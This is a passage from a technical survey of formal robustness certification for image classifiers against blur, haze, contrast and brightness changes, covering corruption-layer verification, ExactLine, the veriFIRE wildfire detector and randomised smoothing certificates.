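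The four failures at level 0.2 are a little surprising, because a 3×3 box blur at that level leaves the centre pixel with 82% of the weight. The count is the same for every kernel size and for sharpening, probably because the same few pictures were close to a wrong label before any filter was applied.

Inferring one result from another is less safe down a column than along a row, because stronger levels of one kernel include the weaker ones, while a larger kernel does not include a smaller one. For example, up to level 0.6, the network withstood 7×7 blur on 38 pictures but 5×5 blur on only 35. A certificate for 9×9 blur therefore does not establish whether the network withstands 5×5 blur.

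Sharpening did little harm, and the ResNet18 still had certificates for 40 of its 50 pictures at full strength with a 9×9 kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio point out that sharpening emphasises texture and edges, whereas blur destroys information. But their corruption layer doesn't limit pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the sharpened pictures can contain values like the 1.5 in the example. As with the runway network, some of these certificates cover pictures that no camera can record.

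### Does the direction of the shake matter?

On MNIST, it seemed to. Three small networks, with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs, gave 45 cases in all. These are the numbers certified at full strength:

| Direction of shake | 7×7 kernel | 9×9 kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical (0° in the paper) | 33 | 26 |
| Diagonal, 45° | 30 | 16 |
| Horizontal (90°) | 39 | 36 |
| Diagonal, 135° | 22 | 13 |

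Brückner and Lomuscio conclude that the networks are vulnerable to diagonal shake, but part of the difference between directions comes from the kernels. A diagonal step from one pixel to the next is √2 times as long as a horizontal or vertical one, so a 9×9 diagonal shake covers 11.3 pixels from end to end, compared with 8 for a horizontal or vertical shake.

A fairer comparison is between the 9×9 straight shakes and the 7×7 diagonal ones, which cover 8.5 pixels. The counts are then 36 for horizontal, 30 for 45°, 26 for vertical and 22 for 135°. Direction still matters, but the diagonals no longer stand out as a pair. On the ResNet18, the effect nearly disappears, with 17 to 21 certificates out of 50 for each of the four directions at 9×9.

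The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) also reports results that are stable across shake angles but vary more with the breadth of the corruption set. The verifier proved 156 to 185 cases safe under a restricted set, but only 53 to 126 under a broader set that the paper calls dual perturbations. Broader sets contain more errors, so some networks that pass a narrow blur test fail a wider one.

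### A cross-fade from sharp to blurred

The formula for the kernel has a simple meaning for the picture. Since the kernel is a mixture of "no change" and the chosen blur, the corrupted picture is the same mixture of two pictures:

x′ = (1 − ε) · sharp picture + ε · blurred picture.

This is a cross-fade from the sharp image to the blurred one. In the example, the sharp value is 0.9 and the blurred value is 0.3, so the mixed value is (1 − ε) · 0.9 + ε · 0.3 = 0.9 − 0.6ε, as before.

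DeepCert's haze formula has the same form as blended blur, with a uniform colour in place of the blurred picture, so both move the picture along a straight line, but towards different targets. DeepCert's contrast change also starts along a straight line, directly away from the mid-grey picture. The path changes direction whenever a pixel reaches black or white and stops there, so the full path is a series of straight segments.

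Haze and blended blur are the same problem for the verifier. It takes two pictures and proves that the label stays the same along the line between them. The second picture could be made with any blur in any image editor, including Gaussian blur, or it could be a second photograph taken through a wet lens.

A very wide box blur turns every pixel into roughly the average colour of the picture, and fading towards that colour is the same as adding haze of that colour. This may be why the larger kernels did no more damage than the 5×5 kernel up to level 0.6. At that level, 40% of the sharp picture remains, and a wide blur adds something like a smooth haze over it.

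### Which real shakes are on the line

A picture halfway along the cross-fade looks like a double exposure, with a sharp picture and a faint smeared one on top of each other, rather than a single picture with half the blur. A camera can produce this by staying still for half of the exposure and then moving steadily across nine pixels for the other half. The light adds up to exactly the 9×9 shake at level 0.5, so the level ε is the share of the exposure during which the camera moves. This assumes that pixel values are proportional to light, which is true of raw sensor data but not of most photo files.

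The 9×9 certificate does not cover a milder shake in which the camera moves across only five pixels during the whole exposure. That shake gives each of the five pixels a weight of 0.2, and no level of the 9×9 kernel produces those weights.

A chain of certificates can fill this gap. Treat each pixel of the sharp picture as a uniform square, and let the camera move steadily and horizontally across a length of L pixels, with L between 1 and 3. The centre pixel gets 1/L of the exposure and each of its two neighbours gets (L − 1)/(2L). The 3×3 kernel gives exactly these weights at the level

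ε = 3(L − 1)/(2L).

When L = 2, for example, the level is 0.75 and the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. So the 3×3 certificate at full strength covers every steady horizontal shake of up to three pixels.

The same calculation works from three pixels to five if the cross-fade starts at the picture with the 3×3 shake and ends at the one with the 5×5 shake. Four such certificates, each starting where the previous one ends, would cover every steady shake up to nine pixels. Brückner and Lomuscio always started from the sharp picture, so they didn't run the last three, but their corruption layer would need only different constants and weights.

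A square window two pixels wide doesn't exactly match the 3×3 box blur kernel. The window gives the side neighbours a weight of 1/8 and the corner neighbours 1/16, while the kernel gives all eight the same weight at every level.

### Gaussian blur follows a curve

Gaussian blur is the usual model for an unfocused lens. As its bell curve widens, the nearest neighbouring pixels gain weight before the distant ones, whereas a cross-fade gives weight to all of them from the start.

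The difference is visible with kernels of five weights in a row. Blending 64% of the sharp picture with 36% of a Gaussian blur of width 1 gives the same centre weight as a true Gaussian blur of width 0.5, but the other weights don't match:

| Kernel | Centre | Each near neighbour | Each far neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, width 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.106 | 0.0003 |
| Gaussian, width 1 | 0.403 | 0.244 | 0.054 |
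| Blend of sharp and width 1 | 0.787 | 0.087 | 0.019 |

In the blend, the far neighbours have about 70 times too much weight. The effect on a pixel is moderate, at most 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 grey levels out of 255. But a certificate covers only the images in its corruption set, and this set doesn't include the image with a true blur of width 0.5.

One remedy is to cover the curve with several short lines and add a small margin. A single line from the sharp picture to width 1 misses the curve by up to 0.06 at a pixel. Adding stops at widths 0.5 and 0.75 reduces the largest miss to about 0.01. If the verifier lets each pixel move by that much in addition to the cross-fade, the three proofs together cover every Gaussian blur up to width 1 for these one-row kernels. The margin lets every pixel vary independently again, but 0.01 is less than 3/255, which competition verifiers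 can handle for small networks.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, have worked out a more refined version for a different curved change, the view from a camera that turns or moves. As the camera turns, a pixel near the edge of a road sign may go from black to white to grey. For each pixel, their method proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the range of camera angles into parts and calculates the pixel's value at several angles in each part.
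2. It fits a straight line just below these values.
3. It uses a limit on how fast the value can change to find the furthest that the line could rise above the true curve between the sampled angles.
4. It lowers the line by that amount, plus a small tolerance, which makes it a valid lower bound.

The upper bound works the same way. The verifier then receives a narrow band for each pixel instead of one wide range. The method was up to 89% faster than the earlier work it builds on, and its bounds were up to 7% tighter. Durand and colleagues did not apply it to blur, but the same steps should work because a pixel's value under Gaussian blur changes smoothly with the blur's width.

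Another option is to train a small network that imitates the blur and put it in front of the classifier, as Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) did for an infrared sensor in *veriFIRE*.

For stored pictures, the easiest choice may be to list and check every picture along the blur's path. If a blur changes the 3,072 values of a small photograph by 10 grey levels on average, and each value moves in only one direction, the path contains at most about 30,700 different pictures. VeriVis checked slightly more contrast changes than that for each photograph. This method works whether or not the path is straight, but each photograph needs its own list, and the list is longer if values reverse direction.

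### Exact answers along a line

When the path is straight, the ExactLine method (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*) is exact and needs neither bounds nor repeated splitting. It follows the line through the network and records every point where a ReLU switches on or off.

For example, the input of one first-layer ReLU might rise from −1 to 2 along the line, while the input of another falls from 4 to −2. Both inputs change at a constant rate, so the first ReLU switches on a third of the way along and the second switches off at two thirds. These two points cut the line into three pieces, and the layer is linear on each piece. The next layer therefore receives three straight pieces, and ExactLine cuts each of them in the same way.

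Sotoudeh and Thakur use these numbers for an imaginary loan system. If the two ReLU outputs were the scores of two labels, their values would be:

| Position on the line | Score of label 1 | Score of label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

Label 2 leads at position α = 1/3, and label 1 leads at α = 2/3. Between these positions, label 2's score is 4 − 6α and label 1's is 3α − 1. The two scores are equal at α = 5/9, so the classifier changes its answer only there.

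If the correct label leads at every cut, that also proves it leads on the whole line. On each piece, its lead over any other label changes at a constant rate, so the lead is lowest at one of the two ends. The cuts are therefore the right levels to test for that picture and that network. For DeepCert's truck, testing at the cuts would have revealed the errors in light haze as well as the one at 0.365.

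Along a line, a network with l layers of d ReLUs has at most on the order of dˡ linear pieces. For two layers of 100 ReLUs, that is around 10,000 pieces, while a general verifier may have to check 2²⁰⁰ ReLU combinations. The number of pieces grows quickly with depth in the worst case, but most ReLUs never switch along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur often needed only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

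One of their experiments nearly produced a haze certificate. To study which pixels influence a network's answer, they followed the straight line from a black picture to each CIFAR-10 test picture. The same line in the opposite direction is DeepCert's haze formula with black haze, from level 0 to level 1. For three convolutional networks, the average number of pieces ranged from about 2,600 to 14,100, excluding some outliers. The same calculation would have given exact haze limits if they had also checked the labels. Two years later, DeepCert's haze proofs still covered only small networks without convolutions.

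In another experiment, on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice in the middle of a region of "weak left". A plot based on sample points had not shown it.

The method took over an hour on very large networks for ImageNet pictures, mainly because of layers that pick the largest of several values. Rounding errors can also shift the cuts slightly. The method works only with a single free input, so it cannot handle even a little independent noise added to the pixels.

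Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, extended the idea to networks with nearly 100,000 units. Their program, ApproxLine, keeps long pieces of the line exact and replaces groups of short, neighbouring pieces with a box that contains them. This approximation may stop it from proving a true property, but whatever it does prove is correct. It can also calculate guaranteed limits on the share of the line that gets the right label, whereas limits from sampling hold only at a given confidence level.

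Mirman and colleagues needed this for curved paths, such as a face that turns from left to right. Most fast verifiers enclose the whole path in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. It therefore includes the average of the first and last pictures, two half-transparent faces on top of each other, and a proof can fail because of that meaningless picture. For Gaussian blur, the corresponding average is the double exposure from the cross-fade. A verifier that encloses the whole range of widths in one convex set has to prove that the classifier is right on the cross-fade as well as on the true blur.

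## Sensor blur in an airborne wildfire detector

The defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem are trying to prove properties of Elbit's airborne wildfire detector in a project called veriFIRE, first described by Amir, Freund and colleagues in *veriFIRE: Verifying an Industrial, Learning-Based Wildfire Detection System* (2022). The blur that matters for this detector comes from the optics of a particular infrared sensor, so Elbit had less choice than Brückner and Lomuscio, who could pick blurs that suited their verifier. In June 2026, Refaeli and colleagues reported proof attempts on 2,011 scenes recorded in flight.

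### A fire smaller than a pixel

The detector consists of two neural networks. The first scans the infrared video and cuts out suspicious spots. The second receives two 25-by-25-pixel frames of each spot, one from before the suspected fire and one current. It outputs a confidence score, and the system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Refaeli and colleagues studied only the second network, which has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 92,481 parameters. Fires that the first network misses never reach the second, so the certificates don't cover those failures.

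The backgrounds come from flight recordings without fires, and a simulator adds a fire to the current frame. Elbit chose τ by running the detector on fire-free recordings to keep false alarms below a required rate.

Elbit wants to catch fires early and from far away, when a fire covers less than one pixel. The optics still spread its light over several pixels, so the fire's appearance depends on the sensor more than on the shape of the flames. Samson, Champagnat and Giovannelli (2009), in *Point target detection and subpixel position estimation in optical imagery*, write the share of the light that reaches pixel (i, j) as

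s(i, j) = ∫∫ h(u − x, v − y) du dv,

where the integral runs over the pixel's area, (x, y) is the position of the target, and h describes how the optics spread a single point of light. With a bell-shaped h, which is simpler than a real lens, the central pixel receives these shares:

| Position of the fire | Blur width 0.3 pixels | Blur width 0.6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the pixel | 82% | 35% |
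| Middle of an edge | 45% | 27% |
| Corner | 25% | 20% |

The same fire can therefore lose more than two thirds of its peak brightness by moving half a pixel sideways and half a pixel up. Samson and colleagues calculated the effect on a simple detector that assumes every target sits in the centre of its pixel. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, its detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 80% when the targets had random positions within their pixels.

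Sensors of the same model also differ slightly in blur width, σ, because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplied a function ψ(x, y, σ) that gives the fire's brightness at each pixel of a 5 by 5 patch. In laboratory measurements, the function's error was well below the sensor's noise.

### Making the fire stronger

One property concerns only the intensity of the fire. If b is the background, t the pattern of the fire and s its intensity, the current frame is b + s·t. With f for the detector's score, the requirement is

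f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for every s from 1 to 2.

The confidence must not fall below its starting value as the fire doubles in strength. This is the same problem for the verifier as haze, because the image changes linearly and a corruption layer with a single input can produce the change.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled all 2,011 cases, each within five minutes on one processor. It proved the property for 1,134 of them (56.4%) and found counterexamples for the other 877 (43.6%).

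The 877 counterexamples are not necessarily missed fires, because a score can fall below its starting value and still be far above τ. Refaeli and colleagues report neither how far the scores fell nor how many crossed the threshold. The two sides of the requirement are also equal by definition at s = 1, so a drop in the sixth decimal place would count as a failure unless the researchers allowed a small tolerance, which the paper doesn't mention.

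In another respect the requirement is too lenient. Refaeli and colleagues call it monotonicity, but a score that starts at 2, climbs to 5 and drops back to 2.1 would pass, even though the detector becomes less confident during the drop while the fire gets stronger. Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method could check true monotonicity, because it divides the line into pieces on which the score is linear, and the score never falls if it doesn't slope downwards on any piece.

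### Every position, blur width and intensity

The other property is closer to what a fire service would care about. The score must stay at or above τ for every position of the fire within the central pixel, every admissible blur width, and every intensity I between a lower limit I₀ and an upper limit I₁:

f(b + I·ψ(x, y, σ)) ≥ τ,

where the patch I·ψ goes into the middle of the current frame. I₀ is the weakest fire that the detector handled satisfactorily in random tests, and I₁ comes from the limits of the sensor. Elbit keeps the ranges of σ and I confidential, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the property is.

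The 877 counterexamples show that a stronger fire doesn't always mean a higher score. Elbit therefore can't rely on checking I₀ alone, which would have let the verifier drop one of the four parameters.

The blur applies only to the added fire. The background already has the blur of the sensor that recorded it, and a sensor with a larger σ would have blurred the trees and rocks more. Certificates for other values of σ therefore cover pictures that combine one sensor's background with another sensor's fire. This mismatch may matter little against a smooth background, but it could matter where the fire has to stand out from fine bright texture.

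### A network in place of the formula

According to Refaeli and colleagues, the manufacturer's function contains nonlinear operations that current verifiers don't support. They therefore trained a small network to imitate it. They drew random sets of values for x, y, σ and I, calculated the patch for each set with the real function, and trained the network to reproduce the patches. The network has four inputs, three hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 units, and 25 outputs, one for each pixel of the patch. Its 18,521 parameters make it a fifth of the size of the detector.

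A fixed layer then adds the patch to the background and passes the picture to the detector. The verifier receives the whole chain as one network with four inputs. The substitute works as a corruption layer, except that its weights come from training instead of a formula.

The need for the substitute depends on the form of the secret function. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended α,β-CROWN well beyond ReLUs, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists exponentials, square roots, sines and products among the operations the verifier supports. A blur formula built from these could be included directly in the query. The lens model that Samson and colleagues use could not, because it contains an integral over each pixel and a Bessel function, which is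 not on the list. A simulation program would be even harder to include.

The substitute could have left out at least one input, the intensity, because intensity only multiplies the patch and the verifier can handle multiplication directly. A substitute with three inputs, followed by an exact multiplication, would have had less to learn and fewer sources of error. For some physical models, engineers can avoid training altogether. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), for example, turns the geometry of a runway camera into a network with weights set by hand.

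### Most of the blur queries timed out

Each blur query had a graphics processor and four hours. The results were much less complete than for intensity:

| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Counterexample found | 877 | 212 |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 |
| Mean time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Mean time for a counterexample | 212 seconds | 43.5 seconds |

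The paper gives the number of blur queries as 1,698 in its description of the experiment but 2,011 in its results. The outcomes add up to 2,011, so the table is almost certainly based on that number.

The paper's average of 2,188 seconds for all blur queries is misleading because it is only correct if timeouts count as zero seconds. If they count as four hours each, the average is about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours, and the whole experiment took some 6,200 hours of GPU time. Elbit would need a similar amount of GPU time after every retraining.

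The detector has the blur property on at least 27% and at most 89% of the backgrounds. The true figure could be well above 27%, since proofs took more than two hours on average and some of the unfinished ones probably needed only a little longer. But some of the 1,251 unresolved cases may contain counterexamples, which are hard to find when they occupy a tiny part of the range.

The difference between 43.5 and 8,014 seconds is normal for this kind of verifier. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN typically starts by searching for a counterexample from many points at once, moving each point in the direction that lowers the score. If it finds one counterexample, the query ends. Otherwise, the verifier uses branch-and-bound, which has to cover the whole range.

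### Why four parameters cost so much

If the bounds become tight enough once each parameter's range is a tenth of its original width, covering the full range takes 10 boxes with one parameter and 10,000 with four. If the ranges have to shrink to a hundredth, it takes 100 boxes with one parameter and 100 million with four.

A verifier can do better than this by splitting unevenly. One of the rules in α,β-CROWN always splits the parameter that contributes most to the looseness of the current bound, and the program can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. But such rules can only reduce the work to a limited extent. Two layers of 100 ReLUs have a limit of around 10,000 straight pieces along a line. That limit is raised to the power of the number of inputs, so it becomes around 10¹⁶ pieces in a four-dimensional box. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*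 (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case no method can do much better than going through the pieces one by one, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems.

The parameters also can't be treated one at a time, because they interact. In the table of light shares, doubling the blur width removes more than half of the central pixel's light when the fire is in the middle, but only a fifth when it is in the corner.

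Refaeli and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the property's dimension and structure, probably correctly, but their two experiments differ in other ways too. The blur query follows a curved surface instead of a straight line, and the substitute adds 256 hidden units with loose bounds. The number of inputs alone doesn't determine whether a proof finishes in time. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) completed a proof for a spacecraft model with seven inputs in 95 seconds, using a small network and a method that splits mainly along the inputs that make the model curve. Varying one blur parameter at a time, with the other three fixed, would show how much each one adds to the verification time.

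The detector's size may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The patch covers 25 of the 1,250 input values and, based on the published layer sizes, can influence only about 6,000 of the detector's 39,600 hidden units. The others are constant for a given background.

Better verifiers should help somewhat. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the calculated bounds to cut away parts of a box that need no further work. This more than halved the running time on a set of control problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A similar gain here would settle the cases that now need four to eight hours.

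### Using failures and timeouts

Elbit's engineers examine the counterexamples for common causes, such as a certain background texture or an unfavourable position of the fire. They then add similar examples to the training data and retrain the network. The counterexamples may be the project's most useful result so far, since each of the 212 found for blur gives the position, width and intensity at which the detector apparently misses a fire it should catch.

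The engineers use timeouts mainly to adjust the verification, such as by narrowing the parameter ranges or changing the solver's settings. Refaeli and colleagues add that unresolved cases reveal weak areas of the model. That is doubtful, because a timeout can come from loose bounds on a detector that works well.

The engineers could learn more from a timeout if the verifier reported the boxes it had already proved. Mathiesen and colleagues do this, and in one experiment they found 29 counterexamples but still certified 99.03% of the input range. After four hours on a blur query, α,β-CROWN may have proved the property for most of the box, and a map of the rest would show whether the hard cases are, say, faint fires near the corner of a pixel.

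### Is the substitute accurate enough?

All 548 blur proofs are about the substitute's patches. They hold for the manufacturer's function only if the two functions agree closely enough everywhere in the box. Refaeli and colleagues checked the agreement on held-out samples and concluded that the error was negligible because it was below the sensor's noise floor.

This argument is sensible for typical performance, but a proof has to hold in the worst case, which samples can miss. Mathiesen and colleagues give an example from another field. Their network for predicting the path of a moving system had a mean squared error of 0.002 on held-out data, or a typical error of about 0.045, but a verifier still found inputs where the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1.

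Comparing the substitute's error with noise can understate the error's effect, because noise varies randomly from pixel to pixel and partly cancels out, while the error can have the same sign everywhere. For example, if a detector adds up the 25 pixels of the patch, random noise of size 1 in each pixel changes the sum by about √25 = 5. A consistent error one-fifth that size in each pixel also changes the sum by 25 × 0.2 = 5.

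The proofs also leave no room for noise. Each one uses a fixed background, including whatever noise was in the recording, and succeeds even if the lowest score is only just above τ. A tiny error in the patch could then push the true score below τ. Arguing that the error is smaller than the noise would be a good defence if the proofs tolerated noise of that size, but nobody has shown that they do.

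An engineer can easily check a counterexample by putting its four parameter values into the manufacturer's function, inserting the resulting patch and running the detector once. Refaeli and colleagues don't report doing this for the 212 cases.

Repairing the proofs takes more work, because the researchers would first need a guaranteed limit on the substitute's error. Mathiesen and colleagues obtain one by splitting the input range into boxes, replacing the true function in each box with a linear approximation plus a proven error margin, and using a verifier to compare the network with that replacement. This method requires some knowledge of how sharply the true function can curve.

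Another method needs only a limit on the slope. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) combines such limits with samples that cover the whole input range to guarantee the accuracy of a network that imitates a controller. For the blur, suppose the difference between the substitute and the true function can change by at most 2 when all four parameters cross their full ranges, on a scale where the brightest pixel is 1. With 50 evenly spaced values per parameter, no point is more than a hundredth of the range from a sample in any parameter, so the error is at most the largest measured error plus 0.02. This requires 50⁴, or 6.25 million, comparisons, which is feasible if the manufacturer's function runs quickly.

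The verifier would then have to repeat the blur proofs while letting each of the 25 pixels deviate by the guaranteed error. Some of the 548 proofs would probably fail or time out, since independent changes to pixels made the runway queries so hard, though those involved 1,024 pixels. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the substitute in future work.

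## Certificates for a classifier that votes over randomly blurred copies

Most of the wildfire detector's blur queries timed out, although that network has fewer than 100,000 parameters. Networks that sort large photographs into 1,000 classes have tens of millions. Randomised smoothing can certify classifiers of this size because it doesn't analyse the network's internals. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which makes many randomly corrupted copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Random tests of an ordinary network can miss a narrow range of corruption strengths where it fails. The smoothed classifier can still be certified because such a range affects too few copies to change the most common label.

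### From pixel noise to blur

In its original form, randomised smoothing adds random noise to every pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the standard guarantee in 2019. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the top label gets a share p > 1/2 of the votes, that label still wins after any change to the picture whose Euclidean length is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left.

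With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, the guaranteed length is about 1.5. A mid-grey 32×32-pixel colour picture is about 28 away from pure white, so this certificate covers white haze only up to a level of about 0.055.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) replaces the noise with the corruption itself. To certify against blur, the smoothed classifier votes over copies of the picture with random amounts of extra blur. The certificate then covers all blur up to a certain amount, rather than all pictures within a certain distance of the original.

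The argument needs a corruption that composes, meaning that applying it twice gives the same picture as applying it once at some other level. Li and colleagues call such a corruption resolvable. If that other level is the sum of the first two, they call it additive. Box blur doesn't compose, because two three-pixel box blurs in a row give weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which no single box blur has.

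### Gaussian blurs add in squared width

Gaussian blurs compose, meaning that one followed by another is equivalent to a single, wider Gaussian blur. A blur of width 3 can be treated as moving each speck of light by a random distance with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. A second blur of width 4 moves it again, independently. The sum of two independent Gaussian displacements is also Gaussian, and their squared widths add. Since 9 + 16 = 25, the two blurs together are one Gaussian blur of width 5.

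Li and colleagues therefore measure blur by the square of its standard deviation, which they write as α. From here on, α is the corruption level ε, so ε = 25 means a blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

### The certificate for exponentially distributed blur

The smoothed classifier draws the squared width of each copy's extra blur from an exponential distribution with mean m. Small values are the most common, and a draw exceeds any value ε with probability e^(−ε/m).

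Suppose the top label gets a share p of the votes on the clear picture, and the classifier then receives the same picture with blur ε. It adds a random blur t to each copy, so by the additive law each copy is the clear picture with blur ε + t. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, ε + t has the same distribution as the draws of t that exceed ε. The vote on the blurred picture is therefore the vote on the clear picture, restricted to the copies with blur above ε.

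At most a share 1 − p of all the copies had a wrong label. In the worst case, every one of them had blur above ε, where they make up a share

(1 − p) / e^(−ε/m) = (1 − p)e^(ε/m).

The top label keeps its majority as long as this is below one half, which gives

ε < m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

For p = 0.99 and m = 10, the limit is 10 × ln 50, or about 39, which corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of 6.25 pixels. The argument holds for a network of any size or design.

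The formula can't be improved if p is the only thing known about the network, because the network's errors could all lie above ε. Even then, the certificate falls short of the network's real limit. If the network is right up to some blur B and wrong beyond it, the certificate stops at B − 0.69m. With a mean of m = 10, certifying ε = 36 requires a network that is right up to a blur of about 43.

The exponential distribution gives larger certificates than other distributions. At p = 0.99, with the random blur scaled to a variance of 1, the certified blur level is 3.9 for the exponential distribution, 3.2 for half a bell curve and 1.7 for a uniform distribution. Li and colleagues also found that the exponential distribution gave the largest average certificates in their experiments.

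### How much blur to add

The mean m involves a trade-off, which Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet by training and certifying a classifier for each of three values. The second column follows from the formula above:

| Mean squared width of the random blur | Share of votes needed for ε = 36 | Certified accuracy at ε = 36 | Accuracy on clear pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 0.0% | 63.4% |
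| 10 | 98.6% | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 53.2% |

When the squared blur width has a mean of 5, the network must classify nearly every copy correctly, including the rare ones with very strong blur. It had little chance to learn from blur that strong, because it was trained on the same distribution and only about one training picture in 1,300 had a squared width above 36. With a mean of 20, it needs to classify a much smaller share of copies correctly, but many are too blurred to recognise.

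The table also shows that smoothing lowers accuracy on clear pictures. An ordinary network of the same design labels 74.4% of them correctly. The smoothed classifier with a mean of 10 scores 15 percentage points lower because few of its copies are sharp, and half have a blur wider than 2.6 pixels. Li and colleagues write that they saw no apparent loss of clear accuracy for corruptions that compose. That is roughly true for brightness, where clear accuracy is 72.2%, but not for blur.

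### Brightness and contrast

Two successive brightness shifts equal one shift by their sum, and a shift can brighten or darken the image, so Li and colleagues draw shifts from a normal distribution. The guarantee is the same as for pixel noise, with the size of the brightness shift replacing the distance. The vote stays the same for shifts smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning class's share of the votes. With σ = 0.4, certifying shifts of up to 0.4 requires 84.1% of the votes.

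Combining brightness with contrast is harder. Li and colleagues first add b to each pixel and then multiply by e^k, which gives e^k(x + b). Applying a change (k₁, b₁) and then a change (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂).

The contrast settings add up, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift. The combination still composes, only not by simple addition. To deal with this, Li and colleagues first calculate how much of the vote the top label could lose if the random brightness shifts had the rescaled spread. With p̃ for the share that remains, and σ and τ for the spreads of k and b, the vote is safe if

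√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

Certifying brightness shifts up to 0.4 together with contrast factors between 1/1.4 and 1.4 requires a far larger share of the votes, about 98% when both spreads are 0.4.

### Results on 500 pictures per collection

Li and colleagues certified 500 test pictures from each collection, using a 50-layer network for ImageNet and a 110-layer one for CIFAR-10. They also attacked the classifiers by searching each corruption range for a level that causes an error, from 100 starting points per picture. The attack columns give the share of pictures that stayed correct throughout the search:

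| Corruption | Pictures | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ε up to 16 | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| Gaussian blur, ε up to 36 | ImageNet | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness within 40% | ImageNet | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness within 40% | CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| Contrast and brightness within 40% | ImageNet | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

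On ImageNet, the method certified 258 pictures against blur, and the attack failed on 263, so only five were neither certified nor successfully attacked. For contrast and brightness, there were 35 such pictures, probably because the two-step calculation requires such a large majority.

The blur range for CIFAR-10 is much more severe relative to picture size than the one for ImageNet. A squared width of 16 is a blur of 4 pixels, an eighth of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, while a blur of 6 pixels is only a 37th of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet picture. Certified accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10 despite the stronger blur, but CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes to tell apart.

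### What the training contributes

The ordinary networks in the table were never trained on corrupted pictures, so the comparison mixes the effects of voting and training. Li and colleagues trained their networks on randomly corrupted pictures, usually drawing the corruptions from the same distribution that the vote uses, and penalized differences between a network's answers on copies of the same picture. For ImageNet, they started from an existing network and trained it for only two more passes through the training pictures.

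When blur, contrast, brightness and shifts of the whole picture were combined, voting certified practically nothing without suitable training. With the same voting procedure, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.0% for an ordinary network, 0.4% for one trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training picture, and 58.2% for one trained with the paper's own method. On ImageNet the figures were 0.0%, 0.0% and 32.8%.

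It is less clear how much the vote adds to the training, because the main results don't include attacks on the specially trained network without the vote. Pautov and colleagues' blur tests, which involved no vote, suggest that training alone helps a lot.

The training also helps with some corruptions outside the certificate and harms others. Li and colleagues tested the classifiers from the four-part combination on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C at the highest severity. These are some of the accuracies:

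| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, smoothed | ImageNet-C, ordinary | ImageNet-C, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 49.0% | 75.6% | 14.0% | 25.6% |
| Motion blur | 54.8% | 70.2% | 14.2% | 11.4% |
| Contrast | 23.8% | 49.8% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Brightness | 82.4% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 35.8% |
| Fog | 63.4% | 62.0% | 24.0% | 18.0% |

The drop for brightness is odd because the training included brightness changes. Li and colleagues suggest that the most severely altered pictures are hard even for people. But the ordinary network got 56.8% of them right on ImageNet-C, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the smoothed classifier did so much worse. Fog is a more practical concern. The smoothed classifier did slightly worse than the ordinary network on small foggy pictures and clearly worse on large ones, so an engineer shouldn't expect certificates for blur, contrast and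 brightness to help in fog.

### The same argument for haze

Li and colleagues' argument suits DeepCert's haze formula even better than it suits blur, although they did not certify haze. Two layers of haze of the same colour equal one thicker layer, because each layer multiplies the share of the picture that still shows through. Two layers at level 0.5 let a quarter of the picture show through, the same as one layer at level 0.75.

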